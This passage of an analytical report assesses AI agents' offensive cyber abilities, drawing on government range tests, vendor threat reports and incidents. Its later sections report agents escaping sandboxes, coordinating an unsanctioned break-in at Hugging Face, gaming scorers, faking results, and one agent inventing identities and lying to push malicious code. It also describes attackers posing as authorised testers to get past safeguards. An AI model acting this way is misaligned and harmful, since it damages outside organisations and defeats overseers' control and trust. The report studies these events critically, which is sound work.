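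A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they effectively began with a foothold in the network, though without a password. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence that they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and another inside.

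Other features made the range easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. However, the British survey cited by Murphy and Stone showed that many real companies are no better at updating their software.

The range's small size could make it easier or harder to attack than a real network. With no cloud services, old equipment or real employees, an attacker has less to navigate but also less to exploit. The models had no internet access, which a real attacker would have. AISI had tightened its controls on such access after agents under test acted against real people, an incident described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI used a limited budget and no human guidance. More of either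 could improve the results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling".

AISI also switched off OpenAI's safeguards on the public versions, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public can get them to do. Without waiting for more realistic tests, the NCSC told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models changes their risk calculation.

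### How far behind open-weight models are

Safeguards on a closed model offer much less protection if an equally capable open-weight model is available to download. Anyone can run an open-weight model on a private computer, where the developer can't monitor it, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare for the best closed models' capabilities as open-weight models take to match them.

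AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated network The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even at release. Open-weight models seem to lag further on long attacks than on self-contained tasks, though AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has so few simulated networks.

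The open-weight models were much cheaper than the Opus models. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models' own safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI asked again.

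An attacker could thus make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If failures are mostly bad luck, those 70 attempts could be more likely to produce a success than the single Opus attempt, but repetition won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI points out that one cannot tell from such a record whether a model lacked the technical skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going.

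A stronger open-weight model appeared the same month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Moonshot later released the model's weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported.

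Kimi K3's average is more informative about the lag than its single success. The average is close to the 16 steps managed by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier, and this fits AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months. The single success makes the lag look very short, because it came only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range.

If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The jump to Zero Energy came even later.

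### What an untrained user could do with an agent

Experts ran AISI's tests, so the results don't show what a person without training could achieve. The RAND study by Sperisen and colleagues addresses this with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the attacker proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of text. RAND had already given these challenges to people in an earlier study. Those participants had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and they had little success with the harder challenges.

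The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus models available to the public in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a program hung. They conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same, and that unskilled people will be able to exploit many systems that lack security updates "very soon, if not now".

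The first conclusion is plausible, but the study did not test it directly, because the researchers operated the agent themselves instead of recruiting novices. A novice might choose a worse goal, misread the agent's report or give up when a program hung. The second conclusion goes further beyond the evidence. The challenges were fixed targets with no active defenses, and an agent's success at a task it finishes within an hour is little evidence of how it would perform in an operation lasting days.

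One agent also used progress that a different model had left on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that if a company cleans up only partly after a break-in, a second attacker's agent could exploit what remains. Traces from two attackers on one system would also make either of them harder to identify. In tests, an agent will look more capable than it is if testers don't reset the target between runs.

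### Adding defenders to the tests

AISI has published no range results from a network where people or agents try to stop the attack. The Last Ones has no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated protection but no security team to act on its warnings. An agent can therefore make noise and retry many times with little risk, and the retries help it finish. On a monitored network, each retry would be another chance to get caught, as the earlier arithmetic on detection showed.

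The available evidence suggests that stealth is improving more slowly than other skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of single challenges. Average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

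That last finding seems to conflict with AISI's, since the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The two organisations used different targets, and "hardened" has no standard meaning. The models' head start on Zero Energy may also explain part of the difference. Together, the results suggest that GPT-6 Astra can take over some well-built networks from the inside, but whether it can do so unnoticed, or from outside, remains unproven.

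Irregular has also designed a more realistic kind of test, *CyScenarioBench*. It starts from real incidents and maps the decisions the attackers faced as an "attack tree", a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions each step requires. Engineers then build a new network around the tree and keep it private, so that no model can have learned the answers in training. A test may cover a single task, one route through the tree or a whole campaign with several possible routes.

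The simulated networks include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. They also include employees, some warier than others, whom the agent can try to deceive. An agent may have to keep up a false identity over several conversations while working out which computers a stolen password unlocks. AISI's ranges cannot test this combination of intrusion and social engineering because they have no users to deceive.

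CyScenarioBench also records how an agent fails, for example by choosing the wrong route, pursuing a dead end or acting on a false belief about what it has already done. These records could help show whether a stalled agent lacks technical skill or has lost track of its plan, which AISI's step counts don't reveal. Irregular admits that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse, and that simulated employees cannot fully reproduce real ones. Its article on the method gives no model's scores, but Irregular has reported results from scenario tests elsewhere, including in its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before.

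Another approach sets one agent against another. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a defending agent checks the system's logs and network traffic at intervals. When it sees signs of an intrusion, it can block connections, stop suspicious programs, change passwords, cut off infected computers or set up decoys. It knows the whole network in advance, as a company's own staff would, and in one set-up it starts work 30 minutes before the attacker. Because a language model chooses each response, the defence varies from run to run, so testers need many runs to tell whether an attacker succeeded through skill or luck.

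A defended range also makes results harder to compare. Sperisen and colleagues note that such tests cost much more to build and that their outcome depends on the defender's skill. An agent that fails against an excellent defender may still succeed against a small firm's part-time IT manager. Testers would need to run the same attacker against defenders of different quality, including one that checks its alerts only once a week.

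## Reported attacks in which people used agents

Tests on simulated networks show what agents can do, but evidence of how criminals and governments have used them comes largely from the companies that sell the models. Anthropic, which has published some of the most detailed accounts, can see what an attacker asked Claude to do and how Claude responded. It sees much less of what happened to the victim, and nothing of what the attacker did with another company's model.

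### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped the criminal move through networks and disguised malicious programs so that security software would miss them. It also read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote each victim a ransom note with threats suited to its industry's regulations. Anthropic says in one passage that the demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, but mentions demands above $500,000 in another. It does not report whether anyone paid.

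The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions with preferred methods, target priorities and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic says the file was only a guide, and that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take.

Anthropic has not been consistent about how much the criminal directed the operation. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to the security news site OODA Loop. Three months later, the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in the same case. The statements may be compatible, since an agent can take part in every stage while a person directs it, but the second better indicates who was in charge.

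### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a larger operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

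The operators built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs for sub-agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing clients' defences. After a person entered a target, the agents mapped its systems, looked for flaws and worked out how to exploit them. People decided when to move from investigating to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and what data to take.

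Anthropic gives two examples of how time was divided between the agent and the human. Getting from the first scan to a foothold in the network took 1 to 4 hours of the agent's work and 2 to 10 minutes of the human's. In the second example, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours copying and sorting a database, and the human spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The agents also kept records that let the operators resume a campaign days later without reconstructing what had happened.

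Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of their requests, but it does not define a unit of work. In the two examples, humans account for only about 3 to 5% of the time, so the estimate cannot be based on hours alone. The estimate also does not measure the agents' share of the decisions, and people made the decisions with the largest consequences.

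The agents often overstated their success. Claude reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Doubts about the espionage report

Critics of the November report complained that it contained little technical evidence and that Anthropic was describing its own product. Security investigators often publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their records. Anthropic published none for this campaign and named no victims, so outsiders cannot confirm what happened or who was responsible. An alarming account of Claude's abilities is also good publicity for Claude, and Anthropic ends the report by urging security teams to use AI for defence.

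The attribution to the Chinese state is less certain than Anthropic first made it sound. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, attributes the campaign to an actor with a "likely China nexus". Anthropic itself later referred to a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign. MITRE's entry follows Anthropic's account closely, so it is weak evidence that the account is correct.

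The critics' objections have reasonable replies. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities, who could contradict a false account. It also disclosed that few of the intrusions succeeded and that Claude invented results, neither of which helps promote its product. It described the operators as relying overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, not on remarkable new weapons.

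Anthropic's next major report, in September 2026, did include indicators of compromise for several cases. An X user quoted in The National (2026) still complained that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified", but that criticism fits the 2025 report better than the new one.

It is reasonable to believe that the 2025 campaign took place and that agents did much of the work. But the 80 to 90% figure is a company's estimate, made using an undisclosed method, and the public cannot check the link to the Chinese state.

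### The cases of 2026

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". The attackers in the cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Mythos class, so their models were weaker than the best ones in the government tests.

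Anthropic links one Russian espionage operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russian intelligence. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and defence bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They copied email from at least eight organisations, stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

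Agents helped at every stage of the Russian operation, from researching targets to organising stolen data. They also monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware. If a product did, the agents modified the malware and retested it until it was no longer detected. A person still made each targeting decision. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had published its own report in July on the group's method of attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi. This gives the case some outside support that the 2025 campaign lacks.

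Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, used agents to work faster. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of the supplier's customers. The affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In another attack, the criminals used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They often gave agents a general goal and let them explore a network that the criminals did not understand.

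The affiliates also stole victims' access keys for AI services. They used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, which made that company appear responsible for the attacks.

A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its members were undergraduates. The group's agents searched security products and network equipment for unknown flaws, and one process that ran continuously found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public military and government material on a schedule, without supervision. The group's members concentrated on developing the system, using what it found and taking part in intrusions.

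In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, reusing an approach that had already worked on one vendor. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed.

Anthropic also describes a French-speaking activist who, working alone, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform. Claude helped build a search service where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

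Anthropic says none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. Most attackers used familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched flaws. This supports TrustedSec's argument that organisations have more to fear from ordinary weaknesses than from new ones. But the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw, and the group in Changsha was looking for more, so familiar methods may not remain the main danger.

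### The Binance theft

In the largest theft in this record, attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, partly by hijacking one of its own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's investigation.

The attackers first got in during June through a tampered programming tool, which one of Binance's wallet engineers had installed. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September they posed as a fictitious company and approached one of those colleagues, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, they asked the colleague to download a coding test containing malware.

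On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to attack the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. He said every other step was conventional and required no model. Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so it has an interest in how people understand the attack, but the published timeline supports Segal's description.

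Neither Constantin nor Segal explains what the AI tool did. It may have planned and carried out several steps, or only given the attackers the access its owner had granted it. The case is good evidence that companies need to protect their AI tools, but little can be learned from it about how well agents can carry out attacks.

Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the Binance theft. North Korea denied the accusation. Greig also describes thousands of apparently automated transactions that the thieves used to hide the money's origin, but ordinary software can automate such transactions without an AI model.

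By 3 November, companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Even after one of the largest thefts ever recorded, the attackers still had difficulty turning their access into usable money.

### How much the agents decided

The table compares the cases in which attackers used their own agents. Unless otherwise noted, working time includes periods when people may have intervened.

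| Case | Decisions people kept | Decisions agents made | Agents' working time | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Preferred methods and priorities | How to enter networks, what to take, how much to demand | Not reported | Some early attempts to avoid detection |
| Espionage, 2025 | Targets, when to break in, what to take | How to find and exploit flaws, which data looked valuable | 1 to 6 hours in the published examples | Invented or exaggerated results |
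| Russian espionage, 2026 | Each target | How to change software that defenders had detected | Some scheduled jobs ran without people | None reported |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | General goals and extortion | How to explore unfamiliar networks | About 34 hours in one theft | None reported |
| Changsha group, 2026 | Areas to search and use of the findings | Which possible flaws to pursue | Some work continued while people were away | None reported |
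| Attacks on AI companies, 2026 | Targets and final goal | How to test each target | About four days for the campaign | Every route to the unreleased model |
| Activist, 2026 | Targets and publication | How to investigate targets and assess findings | Hours or days at a time | No reported access to many of the 42 targets |

In all these cases, people chose the targets and decided how to profit from what the agents found. The agents decided much of how to carry out the attacks, especially how to get through an unfamiliar network. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's agents attacked the company without being instructed to.

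Agents that worked for longer did not necessarily complete longer tasks. The attacks on AI companies lasted about four days but consisted of roughly thirty similar attempts. These short attacks do not make one long task, by METR's reasoning about repeated mathematics problems. The 34-hour theft also involved repeated work across many organisations. The Russian group's cycle of detection and repair is better evidence of sustained work, because each change depended on the result of the last.

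Results invented by agents may be less of an obstacle for attackers now than in 2025. The criminal who attacked AI companies had agents retest reported access before adding it to a list of findings. The Changsha group required its agents to give evidence and tested suspected flaws on its own copies of the products. Such checks can confirm that access is real, but not that a stolen document is important.

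More autonomous attacks were not always more harmful. Anthropic reports that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Agents reduce the labour an operation needs, but the damage depends on what the attacker gains access to and does with it.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, warned that advanced AI would fundamentally change both attack and defence. According to the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies expected AI to improve defence over time, but also to make attacks faster, larger in scale and more sophisticated.

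This is a forecast and does not document another attack. The agencies have secret intelligence and may know of incidents that the public does not, but readers cannot tell how much of the warning is based on them. AISI's later results on Zero Energy are consistent with the forecast that capabilities would advance quickly, though they do not show that attacks on real organisations increased at the same pace.

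The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* advises organisations to get basic security right, act quickly and make security part of their business strategy. It also warns that assumptions about risk can become outdated within months. Most attackers in Anthropic's cases relied on familiar weaknesses, so the advice on basic security would be sound even if the forecast proved too early.

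### What case reports cannot show

A collection of cases cannot show how common such attacks are. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of these accounts (67.3%) used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The number of accounts is not the number of attackers, because one person can have several accounts and a group can share one. Bans could also rise without an increase in attacks if Anthropic got better at detecting misuse.

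These reports also don't show how many attacks went undetected. Developers cannot monitor open-weight models running on private computers. An attacker using stolen access keys looks like a legitimate customer, and one who uses several companies' models shows each company only part of the operation. In the 2025 espionage case, sustained activity eventually led to detection. A short attack that used Claude only a few times might have escaped notice, so the known cases may overrepresent large and persistent operations.

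It is even harder to know what the attackers would have achieved without AI. Anthropic assesses how much AI helped by looking at an operation's speed, scale and depth, but it cannot compare the results with what the same people would have done to the same targets unaided. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters were breaking into major organisations before agents like these existed. Agents may have helped them reach more victims or only saved them work.

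The activist's campaign is stronger evidence of uplift because one person attacked 42 targets and built a large search service, though that person may already have been a skilled programmer. Anthropic found clearer signs of dependence in a separate 2025 case. North Koreans who had fraudulently obtained remote technology jobs seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude, although keeping a programming job is a different task from breaking into a network.

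Investigators could learn more about how much agents help attackers by comparing one criminal group's operations before and after it adopted them. If the group attacked more victims, spent less time on each and earned more money, while similar groups without agents showed no such changes, that would be much better evidence of uplift than another account of a spectacular attack.

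## Incidents in which agents attacked without being told to

In the attacks described so far, people chose the victims. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents in their own cybersecurity tests had attacked real people or organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products.

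Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

Two researchers from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in a service the agents shared for installing software, and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and about 1,200 eventually did.

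The agents soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the flag, though OpenAI's version did not. They therefore spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and some hoped to find out more about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI said they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

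On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that had leaked online. The next day, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

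Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster, where a security alert exposed them. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI connected its agents' activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

### How the agents worked together

The agents divided up the work without any person organising them. One agent with an unusually large token budget became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others specialised in searching for credentials, attacking particular systems or keeping records. The agents also created personal mailboxes and rules for pausing or vetoing risky actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

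Some agents also gave up their own chances of scoring well to help the rest. The group needed agents to run experiments that would show how the scorer worked but could end their own runs. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers that had little budget left. One reluctant agent appears to have agreed after being told that its score was already lost but that the results could "save hundreds".

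The agents often cooperated clumsily. They overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to stop and made confident predictions that proved wrong. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent could not have reached alone, but they could not determine how much of the coordination was helpful rather than distracting.

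### What the agents seemed to want

To study the agents' motives, the researchers had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The model could assign each agent several motives. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure more generally. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

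The agents had not mistaken Hugging Face for part of the exercise. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined on this point, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and none concluded that the attack was intended. One agent wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" to justify continuing. Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

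The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contained faked results, though all the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was almost always to fool the automatic scorer. They seldom wrote about deceiving people, although one gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description.

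When an agent found a way to send email from a hijacked system, it asked the other agents whether it should email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The agent that vetoed it had found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

### Missed warnings and open questions

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the software service, and OpenAI's repairs happened to erase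 the board, but the managers handling the incident did not realise what the board was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. During training, some agents had earned rewards by probing their surroundings for shortcuts, which made such probing more common. Impossible tasks made the behaviour worse. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

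The outside investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, so it did not cover the months of training or the later takeover of OpenAI's cluster. It also did not examine how the behaviour arose, whether it fitted a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things. Many agents, including the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, or what those agents would have done next.

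OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and the researchers had no access to the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One reader argued in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that such an inquiry would not count as independent in any other industry.

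These limits matter more for the account of the agents' motives than for the facts of the break-in. Hugging Face detected and reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and the two companies separately found credentials that matched. The account of the agents' motives depends much more on a model's summaries of transcripts that people had little time to read.

### AISI's incident

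A week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI had a similar incident, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, and had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

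Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, which weakens the evidence that the models differ. One agent left public messages inviting others on the same challenge to cooperate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. Most of the 19 actions also came from one long effort by a single agent.

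In that effort, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several identities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that the agent mistook two unconnected developers for part of the exercise because of coincidental name matches. One invented identity submitted the code as an ordinary bug fix, and another posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for it. The agent also emailed the developers, pressing them to approve it.

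When another GitHub user warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. It then replaced the harmful part with a new version, publicly claimed it had corrected an innocent mistake, and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm, but warns that in several cases the agent failed only because people were vigilant.

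This case combines this report's two subjects, because the attack on the software depended on manipulating a person. The agent needed the maintainer's approval, so it invented support for its code and lied when someone objected. By the definitions of Akbulut and colleagues, this was deception, and it caused process harm even though it failed. The case is evidence that an agent may try to manipulate a stranger to finish a technical task, but not that it can succeed. The maintainer was used to judging other people's code, and someone with less experience might have approved the agent's.

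### Why the agent did it, according to AISI

AISI's first explanation is that the agent was persistent. It had a difficult goal and kept trying new approaches, some of which involved deceiving people, although nobody had instructed it to do so.

Some tasks were also harder than AISI intended. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. Impossible tasks probably encourage this, as they did at OpenAI. But AISI found similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake cannot fully explain it.

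The agent could reach outsiders because it had open internet access. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The classifiers were off, so no filter blocked the agent, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged the activity on the fourth day.

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or avoid social engineering. It had not thought this necessary for models whose developers had trained them to behave acceptably.

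### Three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The agents were solving capture-the-flag challenges in environments supplied by Irregular. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

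In the first incident, a fictional company in the test shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but carried on, twice reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had written early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026.

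The third incident involved an unreleased research model that scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped on its own. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging because the model was the newest of the three, but cautions that three separate accidents are not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make models act as people intend. That is reasonable for the early part of each attack, since the agents had been told to break into something and misinformed about where they were. But this explanation doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic itself says that, whatever Mythos 5 believed, the model's conduct fell short of what Anthropic wants.

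The rate of about one run in 23,500 is far lower than AISI's one in 12, but AISI had set hard tasks and deliberately allowed internet access. Neither figure is an estimate of how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so similar incidents elsewhere may have gone undiscovered. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

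### Did the tests invite the behaviour?

The agents may have done roughly what they were asked to do in the tests. Their developers had told them to attack, removed the usual filters and in some cases set them impossible goals. Deceiving an employee is a normal technique in a hacking exercise, so an agent that believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise had little reason to be honest. The Mythos 5 agent at AISI wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have decided that the developers there were part of the scenario. AISI says its evidence on what the agent believed is mixed.

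The other reading is that pursuing a goal led to deception that nobody had asked for. AISI notes that such goal-directed deception was largely theoretical until recently. The cover-up after the public warning is hard to blame on a badly worded task. The agents at Hugging Face also knew they were outside their task, so a mistaken belief about a simulation can't explain that attack.

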